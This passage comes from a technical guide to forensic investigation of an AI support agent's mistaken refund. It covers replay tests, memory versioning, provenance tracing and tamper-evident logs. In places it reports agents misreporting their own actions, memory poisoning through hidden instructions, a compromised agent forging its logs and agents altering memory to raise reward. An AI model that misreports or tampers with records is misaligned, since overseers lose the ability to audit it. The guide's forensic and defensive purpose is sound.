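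Some of this is harmless, since a useful summary leaves out routine steps. The one-in-eleven figure is also rough because the method matched each statement to at most one action, even a statement like "I checked all the configuration files." It matters more for an investigation that the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its final message tended to resemble the plan instead of what it did. An agent's account may therefore be least reliable when something unexpected happened.

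It is hard to catch these errors by asking a second model to check the account. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a model to judge whether the log supported an agent's statements, and it agreed with a human reader in only 55 of 99 sampled cases. In 37 of the other 44, the model accepted a statement that the human rejected. Because this check failed, they drew no conclusions about how often agents make false statements. All the sessions were coding work, so the figures may not carry over to a support agent. But the refund investigator would be questioning the agent 40 days later in a new session, which is a harder test.

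Querying the agent's memory can also alter the evidence. OpenClaw decides which short-term notes to move into MEMORY.md partly by how often they come up, how well they match the searches that find them, and how many different searches find them. These three signals make up 69% of the basic score. An investigator who asks about Aster in five different ways could push an old note over the threshold for promotion, and the next consolidation at 03:00 might then rewrite MEMORY.md.

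Consolidation also uses the transcripts of interactive sessions. OpenClaw removes recalled memories from them so that it doesn't learn the same thing twice, but the investigator's words remain. A question like "Wasn't Aster on the Enterprise plan in June?" could be stored as a fact about Aster. The agent might also edit a file directly if it notices during the conversation that something in it looks wrong.

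Investigators who want to question the agent should first copy everything, then do so on a separate machine with a restored store and no connection to live tools. The agent's answers can point to a file or session that everyone had overlooked, but any statement in the final report must rest on what the investigators find there. They also need this isolated copy for a replay, in which they give the agent the original request again and watch what it does.

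## Testing whether the restored memory explains the action

Suppose the investigator has established that the store held "Enterprise" at 14:32 on 10 June and, from the read record, that this memory reached the model. Something else could still have caused the refund. Aster may have claimed to be an Enterprise customer in the chat, or the agent may refund anyone who insists. Reading the transcript more closely can't settle this, because the wrong memory and the refund both appear in it whichever explanation is true.

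Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that anyone who attributes an agent's behavior to its history should test the claim by restoring the agent to a point partway through the task, changing only the history it sees, and letting it continue. Few researchers do this. When two language models used summaries to classify 41 papers on agent failures, one found a single paper that restored a working state and continued the same agent, and the other found three.

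### The replay test

For the refund, the experiment compares two versions of one memory:

1. Restore the store as of log position 10,803 on a machine with no connection to customers, payments or the live memory.
2. Load the prompt, tool definitions, model version and settings listed in the shared marker, and set the clock to 14:31 on 10 June.
3. Replace the payment tool with a stand-in that records each call and pays nobody. Have the other tools return the results they gave on the day.
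4. Give the agent the original conversation up to the moment before it searched its memory, let it continue, and note whether it tries to refund more than $500 without sign-off.
5. Do this 20 times with "Aster is on the Enterprise plan" in memory and 20 times with "Aster is on the Standard plan".

Each run needs a fresh copy of the store, because the agent may write to memory during the run. Alternating between the two versions helps ensure that if a hosted model changes during testing, the change affects both about equally.

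A replay has to start before the agent decides what to do, which is usually earlier than the harmful action. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) holds everything before the decision fixed and changes only the model's context at that point, because a rerun of the whole task can diverge for unrelated reasons. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) gives the example of a support agent that looks up an order, decides to refund it and then calls the refund tool. A replay that starts at the tool call is too late, because the agent has already decided. An investigator who has the model's exact saved input can start after the memory search and swap the sentence in that input. This avoids repeating a vector search and tests only whether the agent relied on the text.

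Running each version once would prove little, because a hosted model can answer the same input differently even with the same seed and settings. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to a hosted model, and none of the four pairs of calls they could compare gave the same reply. On a system they controlled, all 34 calls matched.

Suppose the 40 runs give these results:

| Plan in memory | Runs with a refund above $500 | Rate | 95% interval |
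|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 18 of 20 | 90% | 70–97% |
| Standard | 1 of 20 | 5% | 1–24% |

These are Wilson intervals, which work reasonably well for small samples and extreme rates. The rates differ by 85 percentage points, with an interval of about 58 to 93. Twenty runs each are plenty for an effect of this size. If the counts had been 14 and 8, the interval for the difference would have been about −1 to 54 points, and the investigator would have needed more runs.

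### Choosing what to change

Deleting the suspect memory may not stop the refunds even if that memory caused them, because an agent with no plan in memory might take the customer's word and pay anyway. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls a record "decision-critical" if changing or removing it changes the proposed action while everything else stays fixed. On 150 coding tasks, the agent behaved correctly and safely in 80.7% of cases with a correct record, 38.7% with a corrupted one and 45.3% with none. Correcting the corrupted record therefore made a difference of 42 percentage points, but an investigator who only deleted it would have seen a difference of 6.6 points and could have dismissed the record as a minor factor.

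Editing a memory can also affect behavior for reasons unrelated to the fact it contains. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) therefore compared replacing a robot's memory with a history from the opposite task and replacing it with the robot's own history. If the content matters, only the opposite-task history should redirect the robot. The refund investigator can add 20 runs in which the memory is reworded as "Aster has the Enterprise plan". If refunds become rare in those runs too, the wording affects the outcome and the original comparison is hard to interpret.

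A good edit should not change unrelated behavior. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) erased every mention of one building technique from an agent's memory files. The agent's average tower count fell from six to two, while its scores on three other goals stayed the same. For the refund agent, the equivalent check is to replay another customer's request with both versions of Aster's memory.

The edit also has to cover every copy of the fact. If a second note described Aster as an Enterprise customer, correcting only mem-17 might change nothing, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that mem-17 played no part. The investigator can make the opposite mistake when two memories cause the action only in combination, such as Aster's plan and a note that Enterprise refunds need no sign-off. Correcting either one stops the refund, so each looks fully responsible. Shah handles this problem for steps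 in a run by averaging each step's effect over different combinations of the others. In a simulated failure that needed two steps, the method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45 of the responsibility. With two memories, the investigator can test all four combinations of original and corrected versions.

### Checking the restored agent against the original

The runs with the unedited memory also show whether the restoration worked. Pakhomov and Nijkamp took snapshots at 24 points in simulated tasks whose tools failed at random, restored each snapshot five times and let a fixed program continue the task. The five copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had matching hashes but didn't include the position in the random number sequence that determined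 which calls failed. Once the researchers also saved that position, every copy matched the original.

That experiment used no language model, and the task's final result never changed, so it can't show how often such gaps alter an agent's decisions. It does show that agreement among restored copies is poor evidence of a faithful restoration. The refund investigator should therefore compare the replays with the transcript of 10 June, checking whether the agent searches for similar words, retrieves mem-17 and mem-42, and pays about $4,800.

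### What the rates support

In the restored setup, the agent made 18 refunds when its memory listed Aster on the Enterprise plan and 1 when it listed the correct plan, Standard. This suggests that in this setup the agent usually makes the refund with the Enterprise entry and rarely with the Standard one. It doesn't prove that the memory caused the refund on 10 June, which could have been a case like the single refund made with the correct plan in memory.

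A short calculation gives an idea of how likely that is. If the true rates are 90% and 5%, then on 100 occasions like this one the agent would make 90 refunds with the wrong memory and 5 with the right one. Even if those 5 are all among the 90, at least 85 of the 90 would not have happened with the right memory:

(0.90 − 0.05) / 0.90 ≈ 94%

The memory therefore very probably caused the refund on 10 June, provided the replays resemble the real run in everything that matters. The replays can't confirm that they do, and the two rates are estimates from 20 runs each.

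Other patterns point the investigator elsewhere:

| Refunds with "Enterprise" | Refunds with "Standard" | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Frequent | Something else is enough, such as the customer's own claim or an instruction the agent ignores |
| Rare | Rare | The restored setup lacks something from 10 June, or the refund was an unlikely event |

The comparison also leaves out any effects the memory had before the replay starts. Suppose the agent had marked Aster's account "priority" on 3 June because it believed Aster was on Enterprise. The mark would be present in all 40 runs and might make refunds more likely in every one, so the test would understate the memory's influence. Pakhomov and Nijkamp advise measuring the total effect by starting the replay before the first such change or by correcting the outside state along with the history.

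### ChronoMem

A replay works only if the agent behaves as though nothing after 10 June had happened. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that had already taken in later information. The paper's system adds version control to the memory of agents built with Google's open-source Agent Development Kit (ADK).

Each time the agent writes to memory, ChronoMem adds the change to a log, saves a snapshot of the whole memory with a short description of what changed, and moves a pointer called HEAD to the new version. The agent can read only the version that HEAD points to. Restoring a past state means loading its snapshot and moving HEAD back.

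Users can choose a version by its identifier or in plain language, for instance by asking to go back to before a conversation about a trip to Paris. ChronoMem searches the descriptions by keyword and by embedding, then merges the two ranked lists with the formula

score(v) = 1/(k + r₁) + 1/(k + r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are version v's positions in the lists and k is a constant, usually 60. A second model reranks the best candidates and picks one.

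The test used two benchmarks of long interactions, LoCoMo and MemoryAgentBench. The agent first took in a whole history. It then received a request to go back to an earlier point, and had to answer questions or write a summary as if the later updates had never occurred. Su and colleagues compared ChronoMem with three methods that restore nothing. The first only instructs the model to go back, the second gives it the full history along with that instruction, and the third retrieves memories similar to the question. The ranges cover three small open models:

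| Method | LoCoMo answers (F1) | MemoryAgentBench answers (accuracy) | LoCoMo summaries (ROUGE-1) | MemoryAgentBench summaries (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 0.9–2.8% | 0–1.2% | 0.04–0.10 | 0–3% |
| Full history and instruction | 13.5–20.6% | 14.9–24.7% | 0.11–0.17 | 1–8% |
| Similarity search only | 19.4–28.9% | 31.0–35.5% | 0.14–0.21 | 0–3% |
| ChronoMem | 31.3–38.5% | 44.6–55.1% | 0.17–0.25 | 7–14% |

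(F1 and ROUGE-1 measure overlap with a reference text.)

The comparison with instructions is the most relevant to an investigation because it suggests that telling a live agent to "answer as you would have on 10 June" is a poor substitute for restoring its memory. Current models are far more capable than the three tested and might follow the instruction better, but an investigator who restores the memory doesn't have to rely on that.

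The scores for choosing a version matter mainly to users who want to undo a change, because an investigator with a time or log position can look up the version's identifier directly. On LoCoMo, ChronoMem picked exactly the right version for 20.5% of requests and came within two versions for 31.2%. On MemoryAgentBench, Su and colleagues report two figures for exact matches, 33.4% and 39.4%.

But choosing the wrong version also affects the answer scores. The best model scored 38.5% on LoCoMo questions although ChronoMem restored the right version only 20.5% of the time, so at least 18 of those points came from runs with the wrong version. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the right version was restored. The study doesn't report scores for versions selected by identifier, which would have been the closest match to an investigator's replay. It also doesn't report how often answers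 used later information.

An investigator should never use ChronoMem's rollback on the original store, because it removes all later versions. Rolling back to 10 June would delete the versions saved at the 12 June correction and the 15 June merge. Rollback then updates any separate search index, but this update may fail, so the index needs checking before the replay starts.

### What restoring memory leaves unrestored

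Agent frameworks often restore a conversation separately from the agent's lasting memory. Google's *Rewind sessions for agents* describes an ADK feature that undoes a chosen request and everything after it in the same session. The feature restores session-level state and files, but not user-level or application-level ones. If Aster's plan is stored in user-level state, rewinding the 10 June session restores the old conversation but leaves "Standard" in memory. An investigator who then runs the agent is testing it with a combination of conversation and memory that never existed.

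Rewinding doesn't happen in one indivisible step, so Google advises against using it on an active session. The undone requests stay in the log for auditing, but the model no longer receives them.

Neither kind of restoration reverses changes in outside systems. The $4,800 has left the account, and the billing system now lists Aster on Standard. The stand-in tools can return what the real ones returned on 10 June, but an agent with a different memory may make a request it didn't make that day. With "Standard" in memory, for example, it might look up Aster's contract. The investigator can reconstruct the answer from the outside system's history or discard the run. Discarding many runs from only one side would bias the comparison, so the final report should give the number discarded from each side.

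Restoring an agent's files can also miss some changes. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* describes a feature that tracks changes made with three editing tools by agents built with its software kit. Anthropic warns that the feature misses changes made through Bash, the command line. If the agent used a Bash command to update a price list it consults before refunds, the rewound directory would still contain the new prices. A file-system snapshot taken before the update would restore the old list.

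The provider may have retired the model version used on 10 June. The investigator can then repeat the test with the closest available version, but the result applies only to that version. For example, a newer model might make the refund in only 3 of 20 runs with "Enterprise" in memory because it checks the billing system first, while the older model may still have relied on the memory. Companies should therefore run the replay before the model's retirement date, even if the rest of the inquiry will take months.

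### Tracing a memory back and forward

A replay tests a memory that the investigator already suspects. Provenance helps to find suspects and to find out what else a wrong memory affected. In the refund case, suppose that on 5 June the agent also used Aster's supposed plan to write a second memory, mem-31:

```
Support chat, 20 May
└─ mem-17 v1: "Aster is on the Enterprise plan"
   ├─ mem-31: "Aster is entitled to phone support", 5 June
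   │  └─ Support call booked, 11 June
   ├─ Refund of $4,800, 10 June
   └─ mem-17 v2: "Aster is on the Standard plan", 12 June
      └─ mem-58: merged with the invoice note, 15 June
```

The investigator can trace mem-17 back to the chat and check whether Aster was on Enterprise in May or the agent misunderstood. *From Agent Traces to Trust* recommends distinguishing raw observations, extracted facts, inferences and revised memories. A backward trace should continue until it reaches a raw observation.

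Tracing forward reveals a problem nobody had noticed. The correction on 12 June changed mem-17 but not mem-31, so the agent may still be booking calls that Aster isn't entitled to. The trace should also include the refund and the booking. Ding and colleagues argue that outside commitments must remain traceable to the internal state that authorized them.

Errors can also leave the memory store and return to it. If the agent tells Aster "as an Enterprise customer, you can call us", Aster may repeat this in the next conversation, and the agent may store it again with the customer as its source. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) separated errors that spread through memory updates from those that spread through later questions. Repairing the memory path worked better than repairing the question path, and repairing both almost ended the spread.

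A recorded link between two steps doesn't prove that one influenced the other. *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (2026) links a tool's output to a later tool call if the same web address, file path or identifier appears in both, and describes this as reuse of a value, "not demonstrated causal dependency". Order in time is even weaker evidence. In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) exclude it when they trace what a faulty memory has affected, because later work may have nothing to do with that memory.

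The method follows recorded links forward from the faulty memory, then clears any item that has support from an unaffected source. If the agent had read a separate order for phone support, the method could clear mem-31. However, one such source is enough to clear an item even when the source supports only part of the item's content. On the main benchmark, the method cleared 141 of 143 derived memories, so an investigator should check cleared items by hand.

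Wang and colleagues used this trace to repair agents in 150 constructed cases. The repaired agents answered correctly in 85.3% of them, compared with 77.3% when a language model selected what to repair. But when the researchers repeated the last request with the repaired store, 26.6% of the successful repairs failed again. For outdated memories, the type in the refund case, 78.1% failed again. Replaying nearly every step reduced the overall rate of repeat failures to 7.1% but needed about 24 model calls per case instead of 6. The method can't reverse a payment, and it depends on the agent having recorded the links.

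### How MemLineage records derivations

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a system that records these links whenever the agent writes a memory. Each entry lists its parents, which are the memories that were in the model's input at the time, and gives each parent a weight from 0 to 1 for its influence. The simplest option is to give every parent a weight of 1. A second language model can instead estimate the weights, or the system can derive them from the model's attention values if it has access to them. When the agent deletes a memory, the system adds a marker to a tamper-evident log and keeps the original entry, so a trace can pass through deleted memories. *MAP-Graph* (2026) uses a related lineage record for memory shared by several agents.

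MemLineage is a security system. It aims to stop text from an untrusted source from justifying a sensitive action after the agent has summarized it into a memory of its own. Each entry has a trust label, where a higher number means less trust, and a new entry c takes the worst label among its influential parents:

label(c) = max { label(p) : w(p, c) > τ }

Here w(p, c) is the weight of parent p, and τ is a threshold set by the developer.

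The main evaluation of MemLineage used a scripted agent and three kinds of deliberate memory corruption. All three succeeded without a defense, two succeeded when the system only verified who had signed each entry, and none succeeded against MemLineage. MemLineage also allowed all four legitimate workflows in the test. Because the agent followed a script, these results show that the mechanism works as designed, but not how often it would help in practice. In a small test with live models, one model took the unwanted action in 5 of 20 runs without a defense and in none with MemLineage. A second took it in 2 of 10 runs without a defense and in none with MemLineage, and a third never took it. The evaluation never tested whether an investigator could use the links to reconstruct an incident.

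The threshold can hide distant ancestors. In one scripted series, the weight at the k-th derivation was 0.9 × 0.7^(k−1). With the threshold τ at 0.3, the untrusted label survived three derivations but disappeared by the fifth, where the weight was about 0.22. An investigator should follow every recorded parent, even those with weights below the threshold.

Missing parent links are harder to deal with. If the agent writes a derived memory without naming its parent, and the system recorded no retrieval just before, MemLineage creates no link and by default treats the entry as trusted. A stricter setting refuses sensitive actions based on such entries, but according to Ouyang and Hou's analysis, it would also block one of the four legitimate workflows. A memory with no recorded parent may be an original observation or a derived one whose link is missing. An investigator can often tell which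 by comparing its wording with what the agent had read earlier in the same session.

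## Keeping the history trustworthy and lawful

Replays and traces are only as reliable as the records they start from. In the refund case, 40 days passed between the payment and the investigation. Several parties could have changed the records in that time, and some of them had a reason to.

### Who can alter the record

The agent can change any history its tools can reach, either by mistake or because a customer's message contained hidden instructions. *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (Darinor, 2026) points out that a compromised agent can write a false record that hides what it did.

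The company that runs the agent may have money at stake in what the log shows. An entry of "Enterprise" means the company failed to update its own agent, while "Standard" lets it blame the software. An administrator may also have a motive to alter the log, and can do so without the company's knowledge. *MutMem* (Saidi, 2026) describes a memory system that signs its changes, but concedes that the access rules for ordinary programs can't stop a database superuser from rewriting the stored data. With a hosted service, the provider controls the only full copy, and evidence is more likely to be lost through the provider's retention schedule than through forgery.

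*Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) proposes four principles for agents that remember past events. People should be able to interpret the memories, add or delete them, and detach them from the rest of the system. Agents should not be able to edit them. DeChant worries that an agent whose reward depends on what it reports from memory might alter the memory instead of doing better work.

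Most of the agents described so far break the last principle because they maintain their own notes. As a compromise, versioning lets the agent edit its current memory but not the record of earlier versions. The agent could still act on a memory it had altered, but an investigator could find the alteration afterwards. The stricter rule is practical when an agent only needs to read information. Anthropic lets developers attach a hosted memory store as read-only, and the file system then rejects the agent's writes. The refund company could keep customers' plans in such a store and let only the billing system update it.

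DeChant acknowledges a tension between letting users delete memories and forbidding agents to edit them. An investigator loses the same evidence whether a user or an agent deletes a memory.

### Hash chains

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. As with git commits, each entry's hash covers its content and the hash of the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th entry, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two texts. The table shows three entries from the refund case, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

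| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 May: the agent stores "Enterprise" | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 12 June: the agent replaces it with "Standard" | 7c1e | b204 |
| 3 | 15 June: consolidation merges the memory | b204 | 59af |

Suppose an administrator changes "Enterprise" in entry 1 to "Standard". The hash of entry 1 becomes e93d, but entry 2 still lists 7c1e, so anyone who recomputes the chain will notice. The administrator could also recompute entries 2 and 3, which would make the chain consistent again but change its last hash from 59af to, say, 0d62. To detect this, an investigator needs a copy of 59af from somewhere the administrator couldn't reach.

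This Python function computes the last hash of a log:

```python
import hashlib, json

def last_hash(entries):
    h = "0" * 64
    for e in entries:
        text = json.dumps(e, sort_keys=True)
        h = hashlib.sha256((h + text).encode()).hexdigest()
    return h
```

It sorts the fields because the same entry with its fields in another order would have a different hash.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a recorder for agents' actions on a synthetic log of 10,000 events. They edited or deleted an event at ten positions, and the hash chain revealed the change at nine. It missed the change to the last event because no later event could expose it. In a second test, they replaced the history from a given point with a different but consistent one, as a careful forger would. The chain detected none of these ten forks, but comparing them with hashes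 that the recorder had published elsewhere exposed them all.

### Merkle logs

With a hash chain, proving that one entry belongs to the log means handing over all the later entries too, including those about other customers. A Merkle log avoids this by arranging the hashes in a tree. Call the hashes of the three entries a, b and c. The log hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash remains, called the root. If the entries don't fill the tree, the recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues built repeats the last one:

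root = H(H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ c))

To prove that entry 1 is in the log without revealing the other entries, the company supplies entry 1 and the hashes b and H(c ‖ c). The investigator hashes entry 1 to get a, combines it with the other two hashes and checks the result against a root saved earlier.

Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes. *Right to History* (2026) cites a result in which the proof for a log of 80 million events was 3 KB. It also describes how Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, uses Merkle trees. These logs can prove that today's tree still contains yesterday's entries unchanged.

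The extra work is small. The full recorder took a median of about 48 microseconds per event and stored 512 bytes, compared with 272 bytes for a plain log.

### What an intact log leaves open

If a log still matches a hash that an outsider received on 11 June, nobody has since altered, removed or reordered the entries behind that hash. The entries may still be false. For example, "Aster is on the Enterprise plan" was false from 1 to 12 June, although its hash was correct throughout. Saidi treats truth as separate from integrity and authorization because a false claim can carry a valid signature.

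The log may also be incomplete. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly don't guarantee that every event reaches their recorder, and an event that bypasses it leaves no gap in the chain. *Mandato* (2026), a design that checks agents' actions against signed permissions, claims that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator. This can be true only of actions that passed through the check, because hashes can't reveal an action that never reached it.

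One way to make the claim testable is to state in advance what the log must contain. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) defines a record that neither the agent nor its operator can later deny or alter. It requires an entry for each action on a designated list, linking the agent's identity to the action's inputs, outputs, and position in the session. For memory, the list should include consolidation and manual edits. Investigators still need the earlier checks to find changes that bypassed the log.

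An attacker who takes over the machine that writes the log can also add false entries with correct hashes, so the chain protects only entries logged before the takeover.

### Protecting the log from its owners

Darinor recommends giving the program that runs the agent a credential that can add to the log but can't read, change or delete anything in it. Reviewers use a different credential, preferably on separate infrastructure. Permission to create a file often includes permission to overwrite one with the same name, so the company should test the add-only credential before relying on it.

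Write-once storage prevents changes to a file until a set date. Amazon's S3 storage service, for example, has a feature called Object Lock with two modes. Governance mode stops the agent and most employees from deleting a locked file, but people with a special permission still can. Compliance mode stops everyone, including the operator and the account's owner. But it also means that a password or a customer's medical details logged by mistake can't be deleted until the lock expires.

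The company can also send the log's latest hash or root to an outside party. This takes 32 bytes and doesn't disclose the log. Suppose the refund company sends the latest hash to its auditor every midnight. The hash sent at the start of 11 June covers the refund, so if somebody rewrote the entries on 19 July, the hash recomputed from the log would no longer match the auditor's copy.

Entries can be changed without detection until the company sends the next hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculate that with one event per second and one root hash per 1,000 events, this window lasts about 17 minutes. At the refund company's 500 writes a day, it would last two days. An agent that writes infrequently should therefore send its hashes on a fixed schedule rather than after a fixed number of writes.

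The outside party may later need to prove when it received the hash. A timestamping service provides that proof by signing the hash together with the time. *Mandato* uses such a service for periodic roots and plans to move to "qualified" timestamps, which EU law presumes accurate unless someone proves otherwise.

### When a blockchain is worth using

Some designs publish the hashes on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. Wright's *On Immutable Memory Systems for Artificial Agents* (2025) describes a system that also makes the memory itself permanent. The system never deletes a fragment, can correct one only by adding a new fragment, and publishes the roots on a blockchain.

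A company doesn't need a blockchain for an internal inquiry. Bindschaedler and colleagues, who favor blockchains for disputes between organizations, consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. A blockchain is most useful when the parties never agreed on anyone to trust. If two organizations have already agreed on an auditor, a timestamping service or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler.

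With one root per 100 writes, the refund company would publish 1,825 roots a year. At the fees that Bindschaedler and colleagues assume, this would cost about $4 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum and about $12,600 on Ethereum itself. A bigger limitation than cost is that the blockchain holds only hashes. If the company loses the log, the published root proves that a log existed but can't restore its contents.

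A permanent memory like Wright's would protect the "Enterprise" entry from consolidation, but it would also preserve every customer's personal details, which may be unlawful. For most companies, an ordinary change log with a hash stored outside it is better, because it exposes tampering and still allows deletion.

### How long to keep old versions

The retention period should cover the delay between an action and its investigation. A company can estimate this delay from past cases, but those cases tend to understate it because incidents that surfaced after the evidence was gone may never have become cases. In an annual audit, auditors can question a payment more than a year after it was made.

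The start of the retention period matters as much as its length. Let a be the age of the memory when the agent used it, and d the delay before the investigation. If a service counts from the day it created a version, the version survives only if the retention period R satisfies

R ≥ a + d

In the refund case, a is 21 days and d is 40, so R must be at least 61 days. If the count starts when a memory is written, no fixed period is long enough for every memory, because an agent may use a memory it wrote years ago. If the count starts when a new version replaces the old one, R ≥ d is always enough, because the old version was still current when the agent used it. A company that keeps its own log should count from replacement.

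The table applies the limits described in earlier sections to the refund case. Each row assumes the company used that system with default settings and exported nothing.

| Retention rule | Evidence of the old plan | Available until | On 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days from creation (Anthropic) | The version of 20 May | 19 June | Probably gone, unless the original memory is still live and the service counts this version as recent |
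| 365 days (Google Cloud) | The revision of 20 May, if the merge updated that memory | 20 May 2027 | Available |
| 48 hours after deletion (Google Cloud) | The same revision, if the merge deleted that memory | 17 June, 02:00 | Gone |
| 7-day pruning (LanceDB), run daily | The table version in force at the refund | About 17 June | Gone, unless someone tagged it |
| 24-hour logs (OpenClaw) | Log lines from the refund | 11 June, 14:32 | Gone |

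The model provider's copy of the agent's input would probably be gone as well. According to Darinor, OpenAI keeps API data for 30 days by default, a period that would have ended on 10 July.

Storage costs rarely justify such short periods. At the 50 MB a day assumed earlier, a year of the refund agent's change log takes about 18 GB. The stronger reason to delete old versions is that they contain information about people.

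### The right to erasure

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets companies keep data about identifiable people only as long as they need it for a stated purpose. Article 17 also gives people a right to have their data erased in certain cases, such as when the company no longer needs it, when the person withdraws the consent the company relied on, or when the company used the data unlawfully. The company must act without undue delay and normally has a month to respond.

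Aster is a business, so its plan isn't personal data by itself. But suppose the first memory read "Lena Ortiz says Aster is on the Enterprise plan". On 1 July Ortiz, who has since left Aster, asks the company to erase her data. Her name may be in old versions, snapshots, transcripts, backups and memories derived from the first one. Ding and colleagues list "deletion propagation" among five properties that an agent's stored state should have, because a deleted record can survive in a derived one. Their list also includes preserving provenance, which conflicts with Ortiz's request because her name is part of the provenance of Aster's plan.

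Article 17 has exceptions for data that a company needs to meet a legal obligation or to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. Other exceptions cover freedom of expression, public health, and archiving, research and statistics. If the company is already in a dispute with Aster over the refund on 1 July, the legal claims exception probably lets it keep Ortiz's statement as evidence. The company would have difficulty using that exception to keep every conversation with every customer in case one is needed later.

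The method of erasure determines what an investigator can still learn on 20 July:

| Method | What remains | What the investigator can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the whole entry | At most a gap in the sequence numbers | Something is missing |
| Redact the content | Author, time and type of change | The agent created the memory on 20 May and changed it on 12 June, but not what it said |
| Destroy the encryption key | The same details and unreadable text | The same, and possibly whether a copy found elsewhere is genuine |
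| Remove only the name | "Aster is on the Enterprise plan" | The plan that the store held, but not who supplied it |

Removing only the name is the best option for the refund inquiry, and it is easier if the log keeps names in a separate field from the start. Removing the name may not be enough if other details in the entry still identify the person. If Ortiz was the only person at Aster who contacted support, the company's other records may reveal who supplied the plan.

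#### Redaction

The redact command in Anthropic's hosted memory stores removes an old version's text, path, size and hash but keeps the author, the time and the type of change. A developer can't redact the current version of a live memory, so they have to write a new version or delete the memory first. After a redaction, session transcripts still contain what the agent read or wrote, and the developer has to delete them separately.

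Removing the hash is sensible because anyone who guesses the text could use the hash to confirm the guess. A system that needs to keep the hash can add a long random value to the text before hashing it, then destroy that value along with the text.

Redaction breaks a simple hash chain, just as tampering does. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder avoids this by storing the text separately. The chain covers only small records that contain the text's hash, so the company can erase the text without breaking the chain.

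#### Destroying the key

If the log is on write-once storage or in old backups, the company may be unable to delete the text. It can instead encrypt each person's data with a separate key and destroy the key when it has to erase the data. Every copy then becomes unreadable at once, unless someone has kept a copy of the key or the unencrypted text.

Destroying a key doesn't erase the data if the company can recreate the key. In the system that Bindschaedler and colleagues describe, software derives each event's key from a key for the whole batch, so anyone with the batch key can derive a destroyed event key again. Destroying the batch key would make the other events in the batch unreadable too, so the company would first have to encrypt them again with a new key. Using a random key for each person avoids the problem. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying keys satisfies the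 GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining details can still be linked to the person.

*The Sovereign AI Horizontal Memory (SAIHM) Protocol* (Jackson, 2026) proposes a common format that stores agent memory as encrypted units. It is an individual's draft, not an adopted standard. In an earlier version, *SAIHM Protocol* (2026), erasing a unit means destroying its key, leaving a marker in its place, and blocking the old content's address. An investigator could then see that a memory had existed and been erased. The draft also derives its keys from a longer-lived secret, so an implementation would have to ensure nobody could derive a destroyed key again.

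Saidi's system takes the opposite approach and forbids ordinary deletion. The only way to delete anything is a signed purge of the entire memory. If many customers share one memory, the company couldn't erase Ortiz's data without erasing everyone else's.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

European law also sets a minimum retention period for some AI systems. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events (logs). As adopted in 2024, Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide or deploy these systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

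These duties don't apply yet. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it postpones the obligations for high-risk systems. Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* gives two new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III, which according to the National Law Review include employment, education and credit assessment
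- **2 August 2028** for systems covered by Annex I, which are part of products such as medical devices and machinery

The same timetable applies to Articles 19 and 26. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows a single rule for the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include both articles. The wording of the basic duty in Article 12 has not changed. Companies should check the retention periods in the consolidated text before their duties begin.

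A software company's refund agent probably isn't high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants and remembers their earlier interviews probably is.

The Act doesn't specify whether the contents of an agent's memory count as logs, and the appliedAI Institute's *record keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. Article 12 covers events that help to identify risks, monitor the system's operation and follow its performance after it goes on the market. The current contents of a memory store are not a record of events, so they probably don't qualify by themselves. A change log fits much better. If a false memory could make the screening agent reject an applicant, records of when the agent stored that memory and which memories it retrieved before the rejection are relevant to identifying a risk.

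A company with a high-risk agent should therefore plan to keep both kinds of record for at least six months. If a service guarantees old versions for only 30 days, the company needs to export them to be sure of keeping them that long.

Under the Act as adopted, only systems for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, must log at least their periods of use, their reference databases and the people who oversee them. Some compliance guides are misleading about this. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, an unfinished company guide, lists these items as minimum contents for high-risk systems in general.

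### Legal holds

A legal hold is an instruction to preserve possible evidence for a lawsuit or official inquiry, even if the company would normally delete it. In US federal courts, the duty to preserve evidence begins when a party can reasonably anticipate litigation. If evidence is lost for good because the party didn't take reasonable steps to preserve it, the court can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. It can impose severe penalties if the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence.

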